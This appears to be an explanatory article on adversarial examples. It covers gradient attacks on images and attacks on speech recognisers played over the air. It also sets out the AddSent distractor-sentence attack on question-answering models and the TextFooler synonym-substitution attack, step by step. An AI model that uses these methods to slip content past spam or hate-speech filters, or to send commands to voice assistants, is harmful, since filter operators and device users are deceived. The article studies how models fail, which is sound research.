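# Adversarial examples in text and speech, and whether they represent real inputs

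## What an adversarial example is, and how text and speech differ from images

An adversarial example is an input built or chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The model might sort photographs, filter email, answer questions about a passage, or turn recorded speech into text (a speech recogniser). Spammers were fooling email filters this way long before the term existed. Research under that name began in 2013 and developed mainly around images, where a change too small to see can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one.

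People make adversarial examples for two reasons. Attackers want to get something past a filter or send a command to someone else's smart speaker. Developers want to find a model's mistakes before its users do. Unlike attackers, they have to consider whether an input built to cause a mistake is related to the errors the model makes on ordinary inputs. The inputs a model receives in use, each weighted by how often it occurs, are its deployment distribution, and an adversarial example may lie far outside it.

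### The image case

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Call the list *x*, and call a second list of the same length *d*. This second list, the perturbation, holds the change to each number, so the altered image is *x* + *d*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial example", looked for the smallest *d* that makes the model give a chosen wrong label to *x* + *d*. They measured size by the ordinary straight-line length of *d*. Most later work fixes a budget ε instead, and measures size by the largest change to any single pixel value:

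maximise *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*), subject to |*dᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

Here *y* is the correct answer, and the loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from *y*. The attack succeeds if the model's answer on *x* + *d* is no longer *y*.

Attackers can solve this using the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss, and how steeply. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that it is often enough to move every pixel value once, by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. They fooled the photo classifier GoogLeNet with an ε of .007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ε of .25, the same method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered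 images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

Their explanation is that many small changes add up to a large one. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If each of *n* inputs changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum changes by 10.5, though no pixel value changes by more than 0.007. Random noise has no such effect because its changes mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues had already shown this difference in a network that classified digits. It correctly classified about half of a set of digits so noisy that people could hardly read them, but none of the adversarial digits, which had roughly a sixteenth of the distortion.

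An attack that uses the gradient needs the model's internal parameters, so it is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs to the target model and see the outputs. The attacker can also build examples on their own model and hope that they transfer, meaning that they fool the target model too. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one network fooled another from 2% to 87% of the time. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong output (the best-known pictures in the 2013 paper were all classified as "ostrich"), while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong output.

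The small budget also preserves the correct answer. If no pixel has changed visibly, the altered picture shows whatever the original showed, so the original label still applies. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe this as a mechanism for propagating labels, which lets researchers score a model on millions of new inputs without paying anyone to look at them. Text can't be changed in small, continuous steps, and its original label can't be assumed to hold after a change.

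### Words do not come in small amounts

An attacker can't add 1 to the word "dog", as *Fall of Giants* (2021) points out. They can swap it for another word or change one of its letters, but neither change can be arbitrarily small. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that, as a result, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, and an attacker can't minimise that distance directly because gradients require continuous inputs.

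Gradients can still help an attacker find adversarial text. Language models first convert each word into a list of numbers, and a gradient exists for those numbers. A step along it usually leads to numbers that don't correspond to any word, so the attacker can use the gradient to decide which changes to try but still has to search. *Adversarial Examples in Text and Audio Data*, a set of lecture slides by Vakanski (2023), describes HotFlip, an attack that uses the gradient to pick which letter to change, and a later attack that replaces each word with a set of probabilities over the vocabulary so that gradient descent works again. The slides' flat statement that gradient information cannot be used on text is therefore too strong.

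The search space is large. If an attacker replaces 3 words in a 20-word sentence and has 50 candidates for each, there are 1,140 ways to choose the positions and 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 ways to fill them, which gives 142.5 million variants. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 40 hours.

No practical attack does that. A common shortcut is to score each word by how much the model's output shifts when the word is missing, then try substitutes for the highest-scoring words until the answer flips. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the documentation of an open-source attack library, reports a run on 200 film reviews averaging 19 words. The model got 43 wrong before the attack. The attack succeeded on 128 of the other 157, an attack success rate of 81.5% (the share of attempted inputs on which the attack makes the model err). It changed about 15% of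 the words, roughly three per review, and needed 33 queries on average. That attack altered letters instead of swapping whole words, so the comparison with 142.5 million is loose, but the gap is enormous. The shortcut stops when it finds a similar sentence that the model gets wrong, which may not be the one with the least conspicuous change. When it fails, a better search might still have succeeded.

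An indistinguishable change "lacks a clear analog in text", according to *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), because two different strings look different, except when characters from different alphabets look identical on a screen. Researchers have had to choose a substitute for "too small to see", and TextAttack sorts attacks by that choice. Some attacks aim for a text that looks nearly the same, with a few letters changed, and others for a text that means the same. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) notes that readers miss certain letter-level changes. According to *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), earlier work that kept the number of replaced words low but ignored meaning and grammar produced incoherent sentences.

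The most serious problem is that a tiny edit can change the correct answer. Removing one letter from "I hate you" gives "I ate you", an example from *Fall of Giants*. A model that then stops classifying the sentence as hostile is correct. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, says that attacks on tasks such as sentiment analysis must not change the "should-be" output, and that few of the papers it reviewed had taken this into account. Researchers who ignore this requirement will count the model's correct answers as successful attacks.

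A person therefore has to check the text for two properties, which *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) calls validity and naturalness. An adversarial text is valid if people still judge the correct answer to be the one the attack assumes. It is natural if people think a person wrote it and no machine altered it. Both properties matter to an attacker whose text has human readers. Hate speech that evades a filter achieves nothing if readers don't perceive it as hateful, and a phishing email in garbled English makes its recipient suspicious.

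A text can be valid without being natural. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) prints two altered versions of a review that praised a film as "graced with" a realism foreign to American teen comedies. One version changes "graced" to "gaced", which looks like a typo. The other changes "graced" to "complied" and "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies". A patient reader might still work out that the reviewer liked the film, so the second version may well be valid, but it is hard to call it natural.

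### Speech is nearly continuous, until it has to cross a room

A recording is much closer to an image than text is. A typical speech recogniser takes a waveform of 16,000 numbers a second, so five seconds of speech contain 80,000 numbers, and an attacker can change any of them by a tiny amount. As with pixels, the recogniser's output has a gradient with respect to these numbers, and a small change *d* can be added to the input *x*. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) used this to make a recogniser output sentences of the attackers' choosing.

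A photo classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while a speech recogniser produces a sequence, and ten words from a vocabulary of ten thousand allow 10⁴⁰ different transcripts. A targeted attack has to get its whole chosen sequence right. *WaveGuard* (2021) explains that when a recogniser assigns a piece of text to each short slice of sound, the attack must produce the target at every time step, and the output for one slice also depends on the other slices. An untargeted attack may succeed without doing much damage. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, set untargeted attacks aside because they often introduce only spelling errors. A fairer measure of damage is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

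In speech, the size of a perturbation is also an unreliable guide to whether people will notice it. Qin and colleagues point out that limiting the largest change works well enough for images but leaves audible perturbations in recordings. A loud sound masks quieter ones at nearby frequencies, so a listener can miss a fairly strong addition during a vowel but hear a faint hiss in a pause. Qin and colleagues therefore replaced the usual measure of size with a calculation, for each short stretch of the recording, of how loud an addition could be at each frequency before a listener would hear it.

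All this assumes that the attacker can give the recogniser an audio file directly. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when the attacker has to play the sound aloud. The sound weakens with distance, bounces off the walls and mixes with other sounds, and the microphone adds noise. Software then filters the signal, discards the silences, cuts the rest into overlapping frames and reduces each frame to a short summary of its frequencies. Any of these steps can destroy a perturbation that depends on exact sample values. The last step also helps the attacker, because many different sounds produce nearly the same summary. The attacker can search among those sounds for one that people hear as meaningless noise but the recogniser transcribes as a command.

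### What the attacker is free to do

Requiring a small change to a given input is therefore only one possible rule, and a strange one for text. Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks into five classes by how much freedom the attacker has. In two of them the attacker starts from an input that someone else supplies, and in the other three the attacker may build one from scratch. Several of the examples below are theirs, and the rest extend the classes to text and speech.

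| Class | What the attacker may submit | Images and video | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A supplied input with changes nobody can detect | Pixel changes too small to see | Almost nothing, apart from look-alike characters | An addition that the original sound masks |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A supplied input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright detector | A film review reworded with near-synonyms | A recording with audible hiss and the same clear words |
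| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks or sounds real | A disguise that security guards accept as a face | A plausible phishing email | A television advert that triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | An advert inside an image, built to pass a spam filter | A spam email that must still advertise something | A recorded sales call that must still make its pitch |
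| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone by its face camera | Gibberish typed into a public service | Noise played to a smart speaker in an empty house |

Research on images started with changes people can't perceive, the top row of the table. Text attacks can hardly ever meet that standard, so most aim to preserve the content, and some also require the text to read naturally. Speech attacks can meet it when the audio is supplied as a file, but they tend to fall into lower rows when the audio is played across a room.

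Whether an attacker needs to hide an alteration also depends on the audience. Viewers of a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed, so they will tolerate an ugly picture. Tonni and colleagues report the argument that someone sneaking an insult past an offensive-content filter has no reason to hide the alteration either. They then turn to cases such as fake reviews, where looking odd defeats the purpose.

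### A game that no real attacker was playing

Gilmer and colleagues built this classification to criticise research on defences. They surveyed well over fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all used the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly drawn input, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the model errs. Many of these papers described grave security risks, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original.

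The standard motivating example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker could instead knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. An even easier attack is to submit unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* calls this the test set attack. Many of the defences it reviewed made models less accurate on ordinary inputs, which made this attack easier.

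Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence for handwritten digits at the time, which had survived every attempt to break it under the rule limiting how much any pixel could change. They ignored that rule and altered only background pixels, which left the digit perfectly readable, and the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, after a median of six tries and with no access to the model's internals.

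Later experience with deployed systems supports this. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined machine-learning products with millions of users and concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to a model's input, and are not limited to tiny changes either. The first claim fits cameras better than text, since anyone who types into a web form controls every character. The second seems right for both.

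Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper with four others, disagreed with part of it. He argued that a standard test set need not resemble the conditions of deployment, and that for security the frequency of errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. He wanted the trade-off to be based on an estimate of how often an attacker is present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a particular defended model beats the undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method are present at least 7.1% of the time. Experiments on the model alone cannot establish whether they are, because that depends on the deployment.

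The complaint applies well to papers that claimed to be securing something. It applies much less to developers' use of adversarial examples, as its authors say, because mistakes found through optimisation are still mistakes and worth removing if possible. But developers have limited time, and whether they should spend any of it on these mistakes depends on what the mistakes represent.

### Three things "representative" can mean

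A "real" input can mean one that a person could have produced. "Gaced" meets this definition because someone could type it by mistake. No camera shifts every pixel value by exactly ε along a gradient, so a photograph altered that way does not qualify.

Calling an adversarial example real can mean that inputs like it are common in use. For a smart speaker, a command spoken over a television easily meets this standard. "Gaced" is harder to classify because that exact typo is surely rare, but typos in general are very common, so the answer depends on how broadly "like it" is defined.

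Or it can mean that the failure has the same cause as failures in real use. Suppose a spam filter lets through any message that contains the word "invoice", and a tester discovers this with a nonsense string that includes the word. Nobody would send that string, but real spam containing "invoice" gets through for the same reason.

The nonsense string does not represent what people send, but it is very useful for diagnosis. Other adversarial examples sound ordinary but are unrepresentative in a way that people can't hear. For example, recordings with a faint background hiss are common, and a recogniser may handle them well. An attacker can follow the gradient to add a hiss that sounds the same but contains a pattern almost never found in everyday hiss, and that pattern makes the transcript badly wrong.

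The three senses also call for different evidence. Asking readers or listeners can show whether a person might have produced an input, and counting in logs can show whether inputs like it are common. A shared cause is the hardest to establish, because it requires repairing the suspected cause and checking whether ordinary errors become rarer. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an early result of roughly this kind. They described their altered images as "unlikely to occur naturally" but revealing of flaws in the model, which amounts to claiming a shared cause without claiming that such inputs are common. When they trained a digit classifier on these images alongside normal ones, its error on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they attribute the gain to regularisation, which reduces overfitting to the training data and can lower ordinary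 errors whether or not the two kinds of mistake share a cause. Many of the later defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased ordinary errors.

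## A misleading sentence added to a reading passage

In 2017 the best programs for answering questions about a passage seemed close to human performance. On the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), the leading system had an F1 score of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people. SQuAD contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. F1 measures how much the words in the predicted answer overlap with those in the correct one, from 0 for no shared words to 100 for a perfect match.

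Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, doubted that these systems understood much of what they read. A system could do well by finding where the question's words appear in the paragraph and returning a nearby name or date. To test this, they added one sentence to the end of each paragraph.

### Building the sentence

Their main attack, AddSent, writes a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but is about something else. Here is an invented passage:

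> Alice Thornbury drew up the plans for the northern crossing at Leeds in 1868. The city paid for it with a toll on coal barges.

The question is "Which engineer designed the northern bridge in Leeds?" and the correct answer is "Alice Thornbury". AddSent has four steps.

1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "Northern" becomes "southern" and "Leeds" becomes, say, "Bradford". If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the paragraph alone.
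2. **Invent a fake answer.** The program sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types and looks up a fixed substitute for that type. For a person, the substitute is "Jeff Dean".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** About fifty hand-written rules do this, often clumsily. One of them would produce "The engineer of Jeff Dean designed the southern bridge in Bradford."
4. **Have people fix the grammar.** Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and one might write "The engineer Jeff Dean designed the southern bridge in Bradford." Three more discard any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

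AddSent then tries every surviving version on the target model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks a surviving version at random, so it needs no access to the model.

In the example, the added sentence shares "engineer", "designed" and "bridge" with the question, while the sentence containing the answer shares only "northern" and "Leeds". A model that chooses the sentence with the most matching words will answer "Jeff Dean". The example is still valid because a fact about Bradford doesn't change who designed a bridge in Leeds.

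Another variant, AddAny, doesn't require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words. At each position in turn, it tries 20 more common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected score most. This can take thousands of queries per question, and the attacker has to see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. The result is gibberish with many words from the question. AddCommon runs the same search using only common words.

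### Models and people on the same passages

Jia and Liang tested the models on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the figures below are F1 scores. The BiDAF figures are for an ensemble of several trained copies. BiDAF was one of the two designs they used while developing the attack.

| Passage | BiDAF ensemble | Average of 16 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
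| AddSent | 34.2 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | 46.9 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddCommon | 52.6 | not run | not run |
| AddAny | 2.7 | not run | not run |

AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison of people and models than AddSent because it uses only one version of each passage. Under AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29. AddSent counts the worst result from up to five versions, which exaggerates the losses for both. People's scores fell by 13 points under AddSent, but people who answer a question five times will sometimes slip for reasons unrelated to the added sentence. When they switched from a right answer to a wrong one under AddSent, they took the wrong answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely did so in 96.6% of their failures.

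AddSent sentences chosen to fool one model were also harder for the other models than randomly chosen ones. AddAny's gibberish transferred less well. The strings that cut the BiDAF ensemble's score to 2.7 lowered a differently designed model's score only from 71.4 to 48.8. AddSent seems to exploit a weakness the models share, while AddAny also exploits weaknesses specific to the model it targets.

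### Too stable, where image models are too sensitive

Adversarial images exploit a model's reaction to meaningless changes. AddSent instead adds a sentence that any reader can see, and the model fails to respond to a difference in meaning, such as between Leeds and Bradford or northern and southern. Jia and Liang call the image models overly sensitive and the reading models overly stable.

In both cases the correct answer stays the same while the model's answer changes, so the scores look alike. But the remedies may conflict, because training a model to ignore small changes of wording could make it worse at detecting that a sentence is about the wrong city.

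This design also avoids the problem that a small edit to a text can change its correct answer. AddSent leaves the original passage intact and confines its deliberate changes in meaning to a new sentence.

### Would a model meet such a passage in use?

Crowdworkers edited every added sentence, so a person could have written any of them. In a check of 100 sentences that had fooled BiDAF, Jia and Liang found seven with minor grammatical errors and one that arguably did answer the question. But a readable sentence can still look out of place, like the added sentence "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." AddAny's strings are not even something a person would write.

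Few Wikipedia paragraphs end like these passages, with an irrelevant fact that resembles a reader's question. Ordinary changes to SQuAD passages lower scores much less. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced the passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only questions whose answers still appeared in the text. Sixteen models trained on SQuAD lost at most about 3% of their score. Scores fell more on some harder question sets. For example, thirteen newer open models lost 22% on average on DROP, which requires reasoning such as counting.

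Systems that answer questions from search results will often retrieve text that is irrelevant in much the same way as AddSent's passages, though those exact passages may be rare. A keyword search selects documents because they share words with the question, so it can return some that don't contain the answer without anyone intending to mislead. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested the effect on nanochat, a small language model, by combining a document that contained the answer with the highest-ranked documents that did not. In one arrangement, accuracy fell from 0.447 with one document lacking the answer to 0.378 with four.

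### Does word matching also cause ordinary errors?

Jia and Liang's analysis suggests that word matching caused the adversarial errors. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under attack, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The added sentence misled the model less often when the original paragraph also matched the question closely. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018), a model scored 52.6 on AddSent with the full passage but 84.2 when it received only the sentence containing the answer. Its errors on the full passage came mostly from choosing the wrong sentence rather than from failing to extract the answer.

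Unaltered questions show a similar pattern. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) found that baseline systems did better when the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question. *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (2022) found that answerable SQuAD questions were harder when they shared fewer words with the passage, and that about a fifth shared very few. Ordinary errors are therefore more common where word matching would fail. A shared cause would produce this pattern, but heavily reworded questions may also be harder because they require a larger vocabulary or more background knowledge.

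In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested more than 100 SQuAD models on AddSent and on new questions about Wikipedia, newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews. A model's ordinary SQuAD score accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in scores on the new questions, but only about 72% on AddSent. Models with higher SQuAD scores tended to resist the attack better, but AddSent also measured something that the ordinary tests did not.

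Jia and Liang came close to testing the cause directly when they retrained a single BiDAF model with AddSent-style sentences in its training data, which raised its AddSent score from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the fake answers, such as "Jeff Dean" to "Charles Babbage", the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Its score on ordinary questions barely moved, from 75.8 to 75.1, but because misleading sentences could still fool the model, this doesn't show whether fixing that weakness would help on ordinary questions. A later variant, AddSent-Diverse, used more varied sentences to stop models from learning such clues, according to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019).

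The case for a shared cause is therefore plausible but circumstantial.

### Bowman's objection

The result became famous, and researchers went on citing it long after the models it tested were obsolete. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objected to this. Jia and Liang's models came before modern pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large amount of general text. Yet Bowman found a prominent 2020 paper citing their result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". He set the best ordinary SQuAD performer from the 2017 study beside two pretrained models:

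| Model | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The shortfall from a perfect AddSent score had fallen from 61 points to 31 in two years. Bowman concluded that there was no reason to expect current systems' failures to resemble the old ones in size or kind.

He is right about the citations, since a paper about 2017 models can't establish what 2021 models do. But his own table shows that the weakness had shrunk, not disappeared. XLNet-Base lost 12 points on AddOneSent, compared with 3.4 for people. Meta later tested models with up to 405 billion parameters on Jia and Liang's set and another adversarial set. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that their question-answering scores on these sets were substantially lower than on ordinary SQuAD.

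### Irrelevant text and newer models

Irrelevant text still misled the leading language models of 2025, and text that resembled the question usually did the most harm. Earlier, in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), four fake paragraphs written to look relevant lowered GPT-4's F1 score from 91.1 to 77.0.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on eleven tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They added a random document, a random chat history, or a distractor that a language model had written to fit the question. The table shows how much the average score fell for four of the models, compared with the same tests without added text.

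| Model | Random document | Random chat | Question-like distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |

The paper's headline is a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models, but that figure comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters. It also depends on the harmonic mean, an average that a single very low score can drag down. With a plain average of the eleven scores, the losses are still large, at about 45% for the small model and about 29% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

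The drops also vary by model and task. On MultihopRAG, whose questions require combining several documents, question-like distractors cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77.0 to 72.4. On competition mathematics, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. Lee and colleagues attribute a fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on a test of social bias to random text, but in their results table that fall is listed under question-like distractors, and a random document lowered the score only to 90.0. Bowman's caution applies here too, because all seven models date from 2025 and these figures don't measure their successors.

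*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of misleading passages (hard distractors) in the text given to a model. Across models and datasets, a disproportionate part of the total accuracy loss usually came with the first 10% of hard distractors. A search system that removes most of its misleading results may therefore recover less accuracy than its developers expect.

Real edits to a passage also still cause some errors. GPT-4o's performance fell by 6% to 8% on edited Wikipedia passages that Wu and colleagues had selected because older models failed on them. However, Bowman warns against reading much into absolute scores on test sets built from a model's failures.

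Even text unrelated to the question can interfere with a model's answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." before the prompt lowered a model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, and the false statement that the capital is Munich lowered it by 2.6. "The capital of France is Paris." raised the score by 1.8, although AddSent would add just this kind of sentence, which states the same relation for a different country. Here the model had to recall the answer from training, so the sentence about France could serve as a worked example, whereas AddSent's sentences compete with an answer in the passage.

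Word matching can't explain the effect of the sentence about computers. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of it to a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They studied open models from 2024 or earlier, most with about 7 billion parameters. Blocking attention to the added text in about ten heads per model restored an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks, and kept most of the benefit when the added text was helpful. They had chosen the heads using a separate fact-recall task, so the repair carried over to new conditions, unlike Jia and Liang's retraining.

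## Replacing words with near-synonyms, and what readers made of the results

Unlike AddSent, which leaves the original text unchanged, a larger family of attacks replaces a few of its words with near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced the best known of these, TextFooler, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and tested it on several kinds of classifier, including ones that label film reviews as positive or negative. On short reviews, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of the pretrained model BERT from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six.

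If the altered reviews still mean the same as the originals, BERT fails on ordinary variation in wording, which would matter a great deal in practice. Several groups have since shown such texts to readers. The readers' answers depend on the attack and on whether the researchers asked about the opinion a text expresses, its meaning or its origin.

### How TextFooler works

TextFooler is a black-box attack that needs the model's confidence as well as its answer. Write *F*ᵧ(*X*) for the model's confidence that the text *X* has the label *y*. The importance of a word *w* is the confidence in the correct label that the model loses when *w* is missing:

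*I*(*w*) = *F*ᵧ(*X*) − *F*ᵧ(*X* without *w*)

If deleting the word already changes the model's answer, TextFooler adds the confidence that the new answer gained. The attack then runs as follows.

1. **Rank the words.** Delete each word in turn, compute its importance and sort. Skip function words such as "the" and "when".
2. **Fetch neighbours.** For the top word, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers. This particular embedding pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. A neighbour needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.
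3. **Filter them.** Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech. Put each of the others into the sentence and compare the new sentence with the old one, using a second model called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Discard any that score below a set similarity.
4. **Substitute.** Submit each surviving version to the target model. If some of them flip the label, keep the one closest to the original sentence and stop. Otherwise, keep the word that lowers the model's confidence most and go back to step 2 with the next word on the list.

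If the list runs out before the label flips, the attack has failed.

Jin and colleagues print a review that reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." They give only the original and the final version, so the order of the swaps and the figures below are invented. Suppose the model is 96% confident that the review is negative. Deleting "contrived" lowers that to 61%, the largest drop for any word, and "totally" and "situations" come next. The neighbours of "contrived" might include "engineered", "fabricated" and "contrivance". The part-of-speech filter removes "contrivance" because it is a noun. Neither "engineered" nor "fabricated" flips the label, but "engineered" lowers the model's confidence more, so the attack keeps it.

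| Swap | The changed part of the review | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| None | contrived situations, are totally estranged | 96% |
| contrived → engineered | engineered situations, are totally estranged | 79% |
| totally → fully | engineered situations, are fully estranged | 62% |
| situations → circumstances | engineered circumstances, are fully estranged | 41% |

The model now classifies the review as positive, though any reader would recognise the same complaint. An attack on BERT took 166 queries on average for a short review, so it tried only a small fraction of the millions of possible combinations.

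The attack's success depends mostly on which words it replaces. When Jin and colleagues picked those words at random, but changed the same share of words and chose substitutes the same way, BERT still classified 68.3% of the short reviews correctly. Casual rewording would do even less damage, because the attack could still pick the most damaging substitute for each word.

The weaknesses also seem fairly specific to one model. On long film reviews, two older kinds of network correctly classified 84% and 85% of the texts that had fooled BERT. This is weak evidence that the altered reviews kept their original verdicts, since a real change of verdict should have changed the other models' answers too. The attacks transferred better on a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, where the older models got only 55% and 58% right. On that task, though, a swap such as "kid" for "girl"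 can change the correct answer.

Jin and colleagues had two native speakers check 100 altered reviews. The readers' labels matched those of the original reviews in 92% of cases, and they rated the grammar 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. Jin and colleagues also acknowledged some bad substitutions, such as "testify the ransom money" in a sentence that originally described a man showing it.

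### A stricter filter

Five researchers at the University of Virginia examined the same output more closely in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They listed four kinds of constraint that an attacker might have to satisfy, and illustrated each with an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

- **Meaning:** "a winter's day" breaks it.
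- **Grammar:** "Shall I compares thee" breaks it.
- **Overlap:** the two texts must share most of their characters, so "5umm3r's" and the like use up the allowance.
- **Non-suspicion:** the text must not look altered. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and means the same, but nobody would take it for Shakespeare.

TextFooler is supposed to preserve meaning and grammar without making readers suspicious, but it often fails. It changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and "great character interaction" to "gargantuan character interaction".

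The Virginia group thought that earlier studies shouldn't have asked readers about similarity, because two sentences that differ in three words can be "similar" even if those words reverse the meaning. The group instead asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an older synonym attack, which searches with a genetic algorithm, averaged 2.70.

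A grammar checker found 39% more errors in the altered texts than in the originals. Many were errors people rarely make, such as "we can appreciative it" and "i can't compares". Wrong verb forms after words like "can't" rose from 25 cases to 328. Judges who saw a mix of real and altered short reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The group then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its filters. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, having chosen both values by asking readers, and they rejected any change that introduced a grammar error. (They give TextFooler's original minimum for words as 0.5, not the 0.7 that Jin and colleagues report.) The attack success rate against BERT collapsed:

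| Test | Original filters | Stricter filters |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| The same task on more varied text (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Readers now agreed on average that the meaning had survived, and could pick out altered short reviews only 58.8% of the time. The filter on the similarity of individual words reduced the attack's success rate the most. Removing it brought the rate on short reviews back up to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

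The looser filters also explain why TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack. With the same filters, the genetic search succeeded more often: 12.0% of the time under the strict rules, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, though it needed over a hundred times as many queries under those rules.

The group's results show that an attack's success rate means little unless we know which filter was used. They don't show that most of TextFooler's successes were invalid, because a strict threshold rejects good substitutions along with bad ones. More importantly, the group required the meaning to stay the same, and a film review can lose much of its meaning without changing its verdict.

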